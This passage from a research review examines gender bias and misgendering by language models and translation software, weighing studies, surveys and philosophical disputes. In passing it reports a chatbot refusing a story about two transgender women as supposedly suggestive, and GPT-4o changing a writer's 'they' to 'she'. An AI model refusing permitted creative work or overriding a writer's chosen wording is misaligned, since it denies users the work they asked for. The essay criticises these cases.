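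Writers therefore don't simply repeat a model's suggestions, and much of the skew comes from their own habits. This makes the third step weaker than Dev and colleagues suggest, at least for stereotypes about men and women. But the experiment did not test whether a suggested "he" replaces a "they" that the writer would otherwise have typed.

Single words may also be a poor model for how people now write with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a message and sends the result passes on any changed pronoun without adopting a belief about it. Baumler and Daumé also cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. This is closer to erasure than choosing between a male and a female president is, because the writers left out things they knew well.

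### When model-written text becomes training data

The last step is a case of what researchers call "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Singular "they" and neopronouns could plausibly be lost this way. Whether they become rarer depends on a few quantities, as a simple calculation can show.

Let *p* be the share of references to individual people that use singular "they" in one round of training text. In the next round, models write a fraction *m* of the text and people write the rest. The models use singular "they" at *r* times the rate in the text they learned from, and people use it at a rate *h*. The new share is then

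$$p_{\text{next}} = (1-m)\,h + m\,r\,p$$

Suppose that *p* and *h* both start at 1%, that models write a fifth of the new text, and that they use singular "they" half as often as their training text did. After one round, the share falls to 0.9%. If human writers stay at 1% regardless of what they read, the share levels off at about 0.89%. If they copy the share in the text around them, it falls by a tenth each round, reaching 0.35% after ten.

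The numbers are invented, but they show that the damage depends heavily on whether people imitate what they read, and the evidence for that is mixed. Without imitation, the loss lasts but doesn't keep growing. To measure *r*, researchers would need to compare models' output with their training text. The ratio of 0.10 from Shieh and colleagues can't be used for *r* because it compares the stories with the population instead. If a developer trained a chatbot to use "they" whenever a person's gender is unknown, *r* could be above 1, in which case the model's output would make singular "they" more common.

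### How models connect gender with sex

A model might use "they" correctly for Sam and still assign a very low probability to "nonbinary" as a description of anyone. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, examined this in 16 open models, from a T5 model with 60 million parameters to a Llama model with 70 billion. Their approach comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that language makes some genders easy to imagine and others nearly unimaginable.

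The researchers wrote openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability each model assigned to seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (an identity in some Indigenous North American cultures). The openings covered ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female. In the largest model of each of the five families, the most probable ending was always "a man" or "a woman". For the largest Llama and Mistral models, it was "a man" for all five typically male characteristics and "a woman" for all five typically female ones. The other three models followed this pattern for most of the characteristics.

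Few people would expect "genderfluid" after "The person who has testosterone is", so a low probability doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to learn the word. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the endings with those of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". The largest T5 model gave all five of the trans and non-binary terms a lower probability than the typical noun. Mixtral, a much larger model from the Mistral family, did so for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

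Hafner and colleagues also gave each model an overall score, which is higher when conventional pairings are more probable than the alternatives. Every model's score was positive, from 0.42 for the smallest T5 to 3.22 for Mixtral. The rank correlation between model size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean that larger models always scored higher than smaller ones.

The score compares common phrases like "a man" with rare words like "genderfluid", which would be less probable after almost any opening, so a model could get a positive score without connecting gender to sex. Another measure avoids this problem by comparing how probable the same ending is after two openings, for example "a man" after "testosterone" and after "estrogen". Most models again linked "a man" to male characteristics and "a woman" to female ones. The larger models did so more consistently, so the finding about size doesn't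 depend on the score alone. The five other terms showed no consistent pattern.

It is less clear how bad the finding is. Most people with XY chromosomes are men, and a model that had not learned this would be worse at predicting text. Hafner and colleagues object to defining men and women by sex characteristics, which excludes trans people and, when the characteristic is the ability to conceive, many other women. But a probability cannot show whether a model has learned that most people with testosterone are men or that all of them must be. The test also covered only English, and it used pre-trained open models, so the commercial chatbots of late 2026 could behave differently.

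### When the identity becomes the whole subject

Being mentioned isn't always an improvement, because language models can associate non-binary people with mental illness. In another test, Hafner and colleagues used openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and 110 illnesses as possible endings. Compared with "a man", the trans and non-binary terms shifted the probabilities toward mental illnesses and away from physical ones, although the shift was not statistically significant for every model and term. Body dysmorphia, an obsessive concern with supposed flaws in one's appearance, was often among the illnesses whose probability rose most.

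Pathologizing means treating an identity as an illness. Hafner and colleagues worry that a medical system built on such a model could attribute a trans patient's physical symptoms to a mental condition. They did not test a medical system or establish how the associations compare with actual rates of illness. The training text presumably included both accurate reports on trans people's mental health and hostile writing, and the test cannot separate their effects.

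Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, asked trans and non-binary people in the United States what they considered harmful in a chatbot's answers. They surveyed 120 people and held five workshops with 20 experts from the community. From the results they built the Transing Transformers Toolkit, or T3, which groups harmful behaviors under Shelby and colleagues' five categories of algorithmic harm. More than half of the behaviors are representational harms.

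T3 lists refusals under erasure. When the researchers asked one model for a story about two transgender women, it refused on the grounds that it should not write anything sexually suggestive. Participants felt that such refusals make trans people seem taboo. The toolkit lists a different omission under reductive gender categories, where a model may discuss trans people but leave out anyone who is not a man or a woman unless the user asks. Several experts also worried about the loss of non-Western traditions, which could make living as neither a man nor a woman look like a recent invention.

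Pathologizing appears in T3 as a political and civic harm, because medical gatekeeping can limit what trans people can do with their own bodies. The participants also objected to milder forms of this narrow focus on being trans. When the researchers asked a model for five plots for a play about a transgender man called Alex, all five focused on his identity. When they left out the word "transgender", none did. Of 104 survey respondents, 59 thought that fewer than half of the stories about trans and non-binary characters should focus on transition, and only five thought that more than half should.

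To show how developers could use T3, Ungless and colleagues tried it on five models with 972 creative-writing prompts and had another language model classify most of the answers. Only ChatGPT refused significantly more often for transgender characters than for others, and no model focused on transition in more than 20% of its answers about them. The researchers call this a "toy example", and people checked only about 2% of the classifications. Still, the results suggest that outright refusal was already fairly rare in creative writing.

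Parsons (2026) reported in *Revealed* on a more recent investigation by the LGBTQIA+ news outlet QueerAF and the researcher Chloe Turner. They put 168 questions to each of three chatbots, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The topics came from a survey of QueerAF's readers and included history, safety, healthcare and politics. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term. Turner concludes that the chatbots' "neutral middle" is "not neutral at all", because it presents trans lives as something for doctors and courts to judge.

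It is hard to tell from the figure how the chatbots used those terms. Questions about healthcare and policy are hard to answer without medical or legal words, and an answer stating that being transgender is not an illness could count toward the 94%. A comparison with similar questions about other groups would have helped. Parsons reports that the framing also appeared in answers to questions about unrelated subjects. A separate count of those answers would be stronger evidence of pathologizing. The investigation covered trans people in general, so it does not show how often the chatbots left non-binary people out.

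### Whether erasure is a harm in itself

None of the counts so far establishes that anyone was worse off. Whether that matters depends on what a representational harm is.

Katzman and colleagues define erasure in terms of a group's standing. Erasing a group is harmful, in their view, because it implies that its members do not deserve recognition. A tagging system that has words for Christian objects but none for a menorah erases Judaism, even if every tag it applies is correct. Sam's conference list would harm non-binary people as a group in the same way. Sam also never got to state their own gender, which Katzman and colleagues treat as a separate harm to Sam as an individual. This harm can lead to erasure when the available labels leave a group out.

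Chien and Danks define a representational harm as a change in what someone believes, notices or feels that may go on to hurt somebody. They treat discrimination that follows as a sign of the harm, not the harm itself. They criticize other definitions for linking biased output to inequality but leaving unclear whether the output causes the inequality or only reflects it. Their main example is a ChatGPT conversation about famous soccer players in which all the visible names are men's. They ask whether a female, trans or non-binary player who reads the list would become less likely to pursue the sport.

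Like Chien and Danks, Corvi and colleagues define the harm by its effects, and they regard Chien and Danks's account as complementary to their own detailed list of kinds of output. But they hold that an output entrenches a social hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, whereas it can change people's beliefs and feelings then or later.

The conference list shows where these accounts differ. If attendees read it and conclude that no non-binary people work in the field, all three can call it harmful, since it has changed both people's beliefs and the group's standing. If nobody opens the list, Chien and Danks would see no harm, but Corvi and colleagues apparently would. Their view is hard to accept unless somebody eventually reads the list or a developer trains a model on it. The most difficult case is a list whose readers all know Sam and ignore the mistake. It changes nobody's beliefs,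 but Katzman and colleagues could still object that it doesn't recognize non-binary people as it does everyone else.

That objection has some force for a list that claims to be complete, but much less for a 100-word story, which has to leave out almost every group. A single story about a man and a woman on a date wrongs nobody. If there is a harm, it lies in the pattern across thousands of stories, and someone has to decide what that pattern should have been. Shieh and colleagues used the population as their standard, while Ungless and colleagues leave the choice to whoever evaluates the system. Corvi and colleagues built their definition of erasure around particular outputs and acknowledge that they did not take an approach based on distributions. Their definition therefore fits a sentence denying that non-binary people exist better than it fits the absence of non-binary people from a large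 collection.

The choice of theory also determines what researchers have to measure. Anyone who thinks that erasure is harmful in itself can count characters, pronouns or labels. Chien and Danks would have to study people, and they suggest adapting psychological questionnaires about things like stress and self-esteem for users to fill in before and after talking to a chatbot. They admit that this is difficult, because some effects might take years to appear, constant surveys would irritate users, and linking the answers to someone's gender would require private information.

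Adding the missing label, the obvious correction, also raises the problem of private information. Katzman and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce one representational harm can increase another. With a third option, Genderify could have called Sam non-binary, but it would have had to guess this from a name or an email address, which don't reliably show whether someone is non-binary. A correct guess could also expose Sam to surveillance, violence or the loss of a job. Removing gender labels avoids the guessing but makes non-binary people invisible again. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might reasonably remove such tags from its photographs, while developers of tools that describe images for blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes getting a label wrong.

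## What misgendering does to people, and the dispute over calling it a harm

Chien and Danks hold that a representational harm is a change in what people believe or feel. If they are right, researchers have to study people to find it. Psychologists have studied misgendering for about a decade, though almost always when it is done by other people. They have found that many people find it upsetting. The evidence for lasting effects on mental health is weaker, and very little of it concerns software.

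### Surveys at a single point in time

*Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada* (Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 1,091 non-binary people in a 2019 national survey. Of these, 59% said that others misgendered them daily, 30% weekly or monthly, and 11% yearly or less. Among trans men and women in the same survey, 25% said this happened daily. Among people who had asked others to change pronouns for them, 76% of those who used only "they" reported daily misgendering, compared with 14% of those who used only "he".

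Most respondents (58%) felt very or quite upset when they were misgendered, 25% felt neutral, and 17% were not very upset or not upset at all. Only 13% corrected the other person most or all of the time. Counting the corrections people make to software would probably miss many errors too, since so many go uncorrected in conversation, where a correction takes a few words.

The survey also measured anxiety on a scale from 0 to 20 and depression on a scale from 0 to 30. The table shows how much the scores of people who encountered misgendering less often differed from those of people who encountered it daily. The adjusted figures account for age, race, disability, income, social support and several other factors.

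| Measure and frequency | Unadjusted difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, weekly or monthly | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Anxiety, yearly or less | −1.66 | −0.73 (not significant) |
| Depression, weekly or monthly | −0.45 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Depression, yearly or less | −2.38 | −0.42 (not significant) |

The only difference that remained significant after adjustment was 0.56 points of anxiety, or about 0.15 standard deviations, a small difference. Well-being showed no significant link after adjustment either. Jacobsen and colleagues were surprised by this, given how upsetting their respondents found misgendering. They suggest that the distress may be intense but brief. Depression was also so common in the sample that misgendering may not have distinguished more depressed people from less depressed people.

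These results don't rule out a larger effect. Only 118 people reported misgendering yearly or less, so the estimates for them are imprecise. For depression, the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points lower to 1.1 points higher. The adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect. If constant misgendering makes someone withdraw from other people and lose social support, comparing only people with equal support leaves that harm out of the estimate.

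According to Jacobsen and colleagues, an earlier study by McLemore (2018) found a different pattern, in which people who were misgendered more often had more depression and stress but not more anxiety. Most participants were trans men and women, and McLemore did not adjust for other factors. *Associations Between Misgendering, Invalidation, Pride, Community Connectedness, and Trauma Among Nonbinary Adults*, a study of 610 people in the United States and Canada, linked misgendering to symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

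All three studies measured misgendering and mental health at the same time, so they can't show whether one caused the other. Misgendering may make people anxious, but anxious people may also notice and remember more of it, and a hostile workplace could cause both the misgendering and the anxiety.

### Being able to use a chosen name

A study of names found much larger associations. In *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms*, Russell, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) studied 74 transgender and gender-nonconforming people aged 15 to 21 in three US cities. All had chosen a name different from their birth name. The researchers asked whether participants could use their chosen name at home, at school, at work and with friends.

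After adjusting for personal characteristics and social support, each additional setting was associated with a depression score 5.4 points lower, a score for suicidal thoughts 29% lower, and a score for suicidal behavior 56% lower. The 56% refers to the researchers' rating of the severity of each person's past behavior, on a scale from 0 to 22, not to the number of suicide attempts. It is also imprecise because the study had so few participants, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 75%.

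Using the name with friends made no significant difference on its own. That may be because 69 of the 74 could do so, which left only five to compare them with.

The data come from 2011 and 2012, and the study did not measure pronoun use. A family that refuses to use a child's chosen name may also be rejecting the child in other ways, which a questionnaire about support captures only in part. Young people who feel better may also find it easier to insist on their chosen name. The results are a good reason for schools to let students use their chosen names, since this takes little effort, but they don't show how much damage a single wrong word does.

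### Following the same people over time

Diary studies come closer to separating the effect of misgendering from the effects of a person's other circumstances, because they can compare the same person's better and worse days. In *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions*, Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues (2024) surveyed 39 trans and gender-diverse people in the United Kingdom every evening for ten days. Most were white, and most were non-binary. Microaggressions are small everyday slights, intended or not. Wrong pronouns were by far the most common kind, reported on 34% of days.

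On days with more pronoun incidents than usual, participants reported more gender dysphoria, which is distress about a mismatch between someone's gender and their body or the way others see them. Each additional incident was associated with a rise of about 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. Depression, anxiety and self-esteem did not change significantly.

The pronoun result came from an exploratory analysis of five kinds of slight and four outcomes. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would be expected to produce one significant result, and there were two. The pronoun result passed a stricter test than the other, so it is probably more than luck, but it needs repeating. It also doesn't show whether the wrong pronouns or the dysphoria came first, since someone who already feels dysphoric may notice wrong pronouns more.

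The researchers found no next-day effect of microaggressions, though they did not test pronouns separately for this. They describe a larger diary study by Puckett and others that did find one. In that study, 167 people kept diaries for 56 days and reported marginalization, which covered rejection and discrimination more generally, on about a quarter of those days. Their mental health was worse on the days they reported it and on the days that followed.

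*The Psychological Impact of Gender Nonaffirmation* surveyed 454 trans and gender-nonconforming people in England twice, 12 months apart. It tested whether people feel less competent, less free or less connected to others when their gender isn't recognized, and then become more depressed as a result. The effects through these feelings were statistically significant but very small. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on non-recognition would be about 0.05 standard deviations more depressed through feeling less competent. The process also has three steps, so two surveys can't measure them all in order.

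Meta-analyses of microaggressions in general also find small average links with worse well-being. One from 2019, which Doyle and colleagues cite, covered 49 studies of racial minorities but only 15 of LGBTQ people, and such studies seldom separate trans people from gay and bisexual people.

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in 2017 that the concept of microaggressions lacks scientific support, and that traits such as neuroticism may explain why some people report both more slights and worse moods. That possibility is a serious problem for a survey that compares different people, but less of one for the daily pronoun result, because a stable trait can't explain why the same person feels worse on some days than on others.

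### Whether the findings carry over to machines

None of these findings is about software. Jacobsen and colleagues asked how often "people" misgendered their respondents, and one of the two pronoun questions in the British diaries was about strangers and acquaintances, so neither study would necessarily have recorded a wrong pronoun in a meeting summary. The participants were also all trans or non-binary, so their answers don't show how the woman from Leeds feels when a translation system uses masculine forms for her.

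There are reasons to expect misgendering by software to affect people differently from misgendering by a person. Trans PULSE Canada's *Impact of Misgendering on Non Binary Peoples Health and Wellbeing in Canada* (2022), a conference presentation from the project behind the Canadian survey, notes that the impact may depend on the person, the place and whether the misgendering is intentional. Doyle and colleagues cite evidence that slights from friends and partners can hurt more than slights from strangers. A translation system has no intentions and no personal relationship with its user. The user can also correct an error in private, without starting an argument.

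But a lack of intent rules out only some of the possible injuries. In *Misgendering* (2021), the most detailed legal account of the subject, the legal scholar Chan Tov McNamarah discusses ten kinds of injury, including humiliation and the loss of privacy, safety and autonomy. A machine can expose someone as trans to a whole team without anyone intending it. McNamarah also distinguishes negligent from accidental misgendering. A developer who knows that a product replaces "they" with "she", and releases it anyway, might reasonably count as negligent.

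Repetition could make a machine's errors worse, since a correction may not carry over to the next document. The Canadian survey can't show whether ten errors a day are worse than one, because its highest category was "daily". A printed program or a medical record may also carry more authority than a remark, especially with readers who have never met the person.

The most direct evidence about language technology is Dev and colleagues' survey of 19 non-binary people. Respondents tried demonstrations of software that finds names in a text, software that matches pronouns to people, and machine translation. For each, more than 84% could think of undesirable outcomes for non-binary people. They rated the potential harm as most severe in translation, which the general public uses more than the other two.

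Some respondents also worried about software that reveals a trans person's former name by linking records from different places. Others feared that automated grading would mark singular "they" or a neopronoun as a grammatical error, or that an insurer's system would reject a claim because the diagnosis did not seem to fit the patient's gender.

All but two of the respondents were white, none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and most lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues present the survey mainly as a trial of their questions. Because the questions were about what could go wrong, the survey can identify possible harms but not estimate how common or damaging they are. The T3 toolkit draws on a larger group but also doesn't record what happened to people afterward.

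Earlier interviews had similar results. In 2018, Foad Hamidi, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Stacy Branham reported on interviews with 13 transgender people about software that infers gender automatically. The participants had overwhelmingly negative views of it and worried about the harm that misgendering by technology could do, though they too were mostly describing expectations.

An experiment could directly compare the effects of being misgendered by a person and by software. Researchers could give people a summary of a meeting they had attended, with either the right or the wrong pronouns, and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that software did. Participants would have to agree in advance to the risk of being misgendered. A gentler option is to add a question to a diary study asking whether a person or software made each mistake.

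### Whether pronouns describe sex or identity

Some people accept that misgendering can upset someone but deny that the speaker has made an error. In *Pronoun Problems* (2023), the philosopher Alex Byrne defends the view that "he" and "she" indicate a person's sex, not their gender identity.

Ordinary usage gives this view some support. English speakers choose a pronoun for a stranger based on what sex they think the stranger is, and they call a ewe "she" without supposing that it has a gender identity. The view can also explain why pronouns matter so much to trans people. If "she" meant only that somebody had asked for the word, few people would care about it. A trans woman who asks for "she" usually wants others to regard her as a woman, and listeners take the word as a sign that the speaker does. On this view, a speaker who doesn't regard her as a woman conveys something they believe is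 false by calling her "she".

One reply is that usage is changing. Many speakers now routinely use "she" for trans women, and a word means what its speakers use it to mean. If so, "she" may currently mean slightly different things to different people, and neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to what the word "really" means.

McNamarah also replies that misgendering belongs to a history of people using forms of address to demean others. White Americans used to address Black men as "boy", and some patients still call a female doctor by her first name while calling her male colleagues "Doctor". These words are harmless in other settings, and McNamarah argues that a pronoun can likewise demean someone whatever its dictionary definition. This works well against the claim that pronouns can't offend, but less well against someone who accepts that they can and still objects to saying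 what they think is untrue.

This dispute matters for only some of the errors software makes. *Sono nato* is wrong for the woman from Leeds on Byrne's view and on its rivals, and so was "he" for Londa Schiebinger. Byrne's view also doesn't justify a masculine default, because a system that writes "he" about a doctor hasn't observed anyone's sex and is guessing from a job title. The two sides disagree completely about trans and non-binary people whose pronouns don't match their sex. In those cases, an output that a defender of identity-based pronouns counts as an error may be correct on Byrne's view.

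### The speaker's interest

Someone who thinks pronouns describe sex can also object to being made to use them differently. One of McNamarah's opening examples draws on Nicholas Meriwether, a professor in Ohio who refused to use feminine titles and pronouns for a transgender student. He offered to call the student by last name only, and the university disciplined him. In March 2021 a federal appeals court allowed his free-speech claim to go ahead.

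McNamarah argues that rules against misgendering can be compatible with the US Constitution because they target harassment at work, serve a strong public interest in preventing discrimination, and don't force anyone to express an ideological message. Meriwether would presumably deny the last point, since he thinks the pronoun itself expresses such a message. A policy can protect trans people and still place a real burden on speakers who disagree, and its supporters can acknowledge that burden.

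This objection is much harder to make on behalf of a machine. A translation system has no beliefs, so the relevant speaker is usually the person who wrote the text. The woman from Leeds is writing about herself, so nobody else's conscience is involved. When GPT-4o changed a writer's "they" for Mrs. Thompson to "she", it overrode the writer's choice, so people who care about speakers' freedom have reason to object too. A conflict does arise when a user wants text that refers to someone else by pronouns that person rejects. The developer then has to decide whether the program should comply, refuse or comment.

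Robin Dembroff and Daniel Wodak propose a different solution in *He/She/They/Ze* (2018). They argue that calling a genderqueer person "he" or "she" is wrong for the same reasons that calling a trans woman "he" is wrong. They also defend a more radical claim, that people should not use gender-specific pronouns for anyone. Their reasons include privacy, since "he" and "she" reveal a person's gender in conversations where it is irrelevant. They also argue that these pronouns create a constant risk of misgendering and encourage people to think of gender as a deep fact about everybody.

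Some of Byrne's sympathizers might accept Dembroff and Wodak's proposal in practice, since a speaker who says "they" about everyone doesn't have to take a position on anyone's sex or identity. But a trans woman who has waited years to hear "she" could experience it as a loss. McNamarah lists "ungendering" and "unpronouning" among the slights that gender minorities experience. The proposal wouldn't single out a trans woman, because it would apply to everyone, but a chatbot would if it said "she" about most women and repeated her name to avoid the pronoun. The proposal is easier to follow in English than in Italian, where new pronouns would leave feminine words like *nata* ("born") and *ricercatrice* ("researcher") unchanged.

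### How much the harm should count

Another objection is that misgendering does some harm, but too little to justify much effort or any restriction on speech. The psychological evidence partly supports this. The adjusted link with anxiety in the Canadian survey was small, and the effects over 12 months in England were even smaller. Better studies, including an experiment on misgendering by software, could strengthen or weaken the objection.

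But evidence of this kind can't fully settle whether misgendering is a harm, because only one of McNamarah's ten kinds of injury consists of measurable psychological and physiological effects. If a form reveals someone's private history, they may have a legitimate complaint even if their anxiety score stays the same. Two people who agree on every result above could still disagree about whether to call that a harm, because the answer depends partly on how much they value privacy and respect for their own sake.

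Researchers can study how often software misgenders people, how upset those people are and for how long, and what English speakers understand by "she". Their findings can't show how much distress justifies asking a speaker to use a word they object to, or that a person has the right to decide how others describe them. The disputes are hard to resolve partly because people argue about the effects on mental health when their real disagreement is about such rights.

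### The US order on "woke AI"

This disagreement is now part of US government policy on buying AI. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. One of its examples of ideological bias is a model's answer that a user "should not 'misgender' another person even if necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse".

The order doesn't name the model, but Google's Gemini had given an answer of this kind in February 2024. A user had asked about misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete and a trans woman, to prevent a nuclear war. Jenner replied publicly that she would not mind in those circumstances. The answer was a mistake even if misgendering is a serious harm, since a serious harm can still matter far less than millions of deaths. The model's absurd weighing of the two is not evidence that misgendering doesn't matter.

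The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order includes "transgenderism" among the concepts it criticizes, but it has no rule about pronouns. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts.

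It isn't obvious which pronoun a neutral model should use for a trans woman. "He" is accurate on Byrne's view, while "she" is accurate on the view that pronouns follow identity. "They" avoids the choice but may satisfy nobody. A vendor could have the model follow the pronouns in the user's text, which would fit the exception for judgments that the user asks for. That would prevent rewrites like the one of Mrs. Thompson, but it would give no guidance when the text contains no pronoun.

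## What a two-gender analysis leaves out

Whatever pronoun rule a vendor adopts, someone has to check how well the model follows it, but most published research on gender bias compares only men with women. There can be good reasons for this. Savoldi and colleagues explain theirs in *What the Harm?*, where editors put translations into only the masculine or the feminine.

### The case for comparing two genders

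The researchers wanted to measure the effort that comes from the system's bias. Masculine and feminine forms are standard in Italian, Spanish and German, so every editor knows them. Neutral and non-binary forms are spreading in all three languages, but people differ widely in how often they use them and what they think of them. An editor who has never typed a schwa will be slow partly because the schwa is new, and researchers can't separate that delay from the time spent on the system's mistake by timing the edit. To include these forms, they would have had to control for each participant's familiarity with them, which they say would have required additional tools and costs. They also stress that studying two kinds of word form doesn't commit them to the view that there are only two genders.

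The standard masculine and feminine forms are easy to compare. *Amigo* and *amiga* differ by one letter, so researchers can ask for the same sentence in both versions and attribute the difference in editing effort to gender. But a non-binary version could take several forms, each needing a different number of edits, and someone would have to decide which one counts as correct.

Small samples can be another obstacle. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people who use a meeting summarizer includes ten non-binary people, and the software has misgendered four of them. The estimated rate is 40%, but with only ten people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. A careful researcher might choose not to publish the estimate.

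This last argument applies to surveys of people, though even there researchers can recruit more non-binary participants than a random sample would contain. It is weak when researchers test software on sentences they write themselves, since they can write as many sentences with "they" as with "he".

The argument about familiarity is stronger, but it depends on the research question. An editor's inexperience with the schwa is a distraction in a study of how biased Google Translate is, but learning about the schwa is part of the burden in a study of what a non-binary author has to do to get a usable Italian biography. *What the Harm?* examines the burden that bias places on people, which falls somewhere between those two questions. Its design is reasonable as long as readers don't treat the result as a measure of the burden of misgendering in general.

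### How a gap can close while errors remain

If a study leaves people out, their costs go unrecorded, and equal scores for men and women can then look like fairness to everyone. The following example is invented. A developer checks a meeting summarizer on 10,000 references to people, releases an update, and checks it again:

| Correct pronoun | References | Error rate before | Error rate after | Errors before | Errors after |
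|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4,900 | 4% | 4% | 196 | 196 |
| she | 4,900 | 12% | 4% | 588 | 196 |
| they | 200 | 40% | 40% | 80 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 8.6% | 4.7% | 864 | 472 |

The developer can truthfully announce that the gap between "he" and "she" has fallen from eight points to zero. But the summarizer still gets "they" wrong 40% of the time. References to people who use "they" make up only 2% of the total but now account for 17% of the errors, up from 9%. Including them in the overall average barely reveals the problem, because it raises the error rate only from 4% to 4.7%.

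The update is still an improvement, since it prevents almost 400 errors about people who use "she". A repair that aims only to close the gap could be much worse. A translation system that chose masculine and feminine endings at random would favor neither men nor women, but it would often be wrong about both. Calado's *Some Myths About Bias* criticizes methods that detect and reduce bias in word vectors for a similar assumption, that the relation between genders is symmetrical and zero-sum.

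CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019) reports that facial analysis services could classify many men and women very accurately but were wrong about trans people more than a third of the time. None of the services could classify anyone as non-binary.

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, argues that an error rate that falls disproportionately on one group is discrimination, even if trans and non-binary people are a small part of the population and every algorithm makes some errors. Keyes also says that trans people already face such errors in almost every setting, so a new system's mistakes add to many others.

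### How common binary designs are

Keyes reviewed 58 papers, published between 1995 and 2017, on software that infers gender from images of people. Besides treating gender as binary, 72.4% of them treated it as unchangeable and 60.3% as something visible in the body. In one paper, the researchers suspected that a picture labeled as female showed "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be trans. Keyes also examined 12 papers that used such software to study people, mostly on social networks, and none mentioned trans people. One of these papers described its three racial categories as limited but listed "male" and "female" without comment.

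Cao and Daumé randomly sampled about 150 papers on language technology that mentioned gender. Only 3.5% of the relevant English-language papers considered neopronouns or "they" for a specific person. Daumé had co-written two of the papers that assumed two genders.

In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) reviewed work on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language software. They collected 126 papers in 2020 and later added a random sample of 50 from 2020 and 2021. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias from ten years of research at four leading conferences or organizations. Of these, 151 dealt with gender.

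| Review | Papers considered | Share that treated gender as binary |
|---|---|---|
| Keyes | 58 on gender recognition | 94.8% |
| Cao and Daumé | 84 on language technology and social gender | 92.8% |
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 on gender bias | 93.6% |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 on gender bias | 82% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 on gender bias | 91% |

The true figure for Devinney and colleagues' first round is arguably higher, because seven of the eight remaining papers never made clear what they meant by gender. The drop to 82% is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample, and more than half of the nine inclusive papers had trouble applying their broader view. Ghosh and Wilson's figure covers a decade, so it can't show whether binary designs have become less common since 2021.

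These counts may also miss some relevant work. Hafner and colleagues point out that researchers usually label studies of people who are not cisgender as work on LGBTQIA+ bias and discuss them separately. A review of "gender bias" could therefore overlook these studies, and a developer who looks up whether a model has a gender bias could find only comparisons of men and women.

Researchers now often acknowledge non-binary people but include them much less often. In the first round of Devinney and colleagues' review, about a fifth of the papers mentioned that gender is not binary but used a binary method, and about a third did so in the second. Ghosh and Wilson found that 138 papers considered only men and women, and that 114 named this as a limitation. The reviews used different samples, so these figures don't form a trend.

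Some of the reasons researchers give for considering only two genders are circular. Devinney and colleagues quote one paper that does this because it follows the literature, and another that does it "to be compatible with existing datasets". Each new binary dataset then becomes a reason for the next researcher to do the same.

Other reasons for analyzing only two genders reflect a real gap in the data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders that models assume for 15 occupations with US labor statistics, which count only men and women. Without a figure for non-binary people, nobody can calculate how often a story about a nurse should feature one. Researchers could still report how often the models wrote "they", since that doesn't require a baseline.

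*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) gave six models descriptions of job candidates in which only a binary marker of sex varied. It acknowledges that a binary marker doesn't capture the full range of gender identity. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, attributes its binary design to "current methodological constraints". Non-binary language is hard to test in German, but the GRUFF researchers tested it a year later.

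### What goes wrong with a third category

The obvious fix is to add a category called "non-binary" or "other". This works less well for measuring how software treats people than it does on a form, where it can help. The customer of the Quebec hair salon could have booked an appointment if the website had offered a third option.

The category "non-binary" combines people with little in common. Some are agender, meaning they have no gender, and some are genderfluid, meaning their gender changes over time. Others describe themselves as non-binary men. Dev and colleagues warn against treating all these identities as a single gender.

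Averages for such a group can be misleading even when every measurement is correct. Cao and Daumé tested five programs that match pronouns to people on 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. They first checked how many of the pronouns the programs detected. All five detected at least 95% of the instances of "he" and "she". On average, the programs detected about 90% of the instances of "they" but only about 13% of neopronouns such as "xe", and two detected no neopronouns. In these documents, 35% of the pronouns were "they" and 18% were neopronouns. A category combining the two would therefore have had a detection rate of about 64%, far from the actual rate for either.

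The third category can also be made up mostly of references to people who aren't non-binary. In a study of news articles, Devinney and colleagues created a category for gendered references that were to neither men nor women. It contained mostly mixed-gender groups, because the articles hardly mentioned non-binary people. The researchers noticed this early and found another collection of texts with enough non-binary people in it. A researcher who had looked only at the totals might have published results about mixed-gender groups, such as committees and families, as a finding about non-binary people.

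Many tests use "they" to represent all non-binary people, which confuses a pronoun with an identity. Such tests leave out non-binary people who use other pronouns and include people whose gender the writer didn't know. A non-binary person who uses "she" would count toward the score for women.

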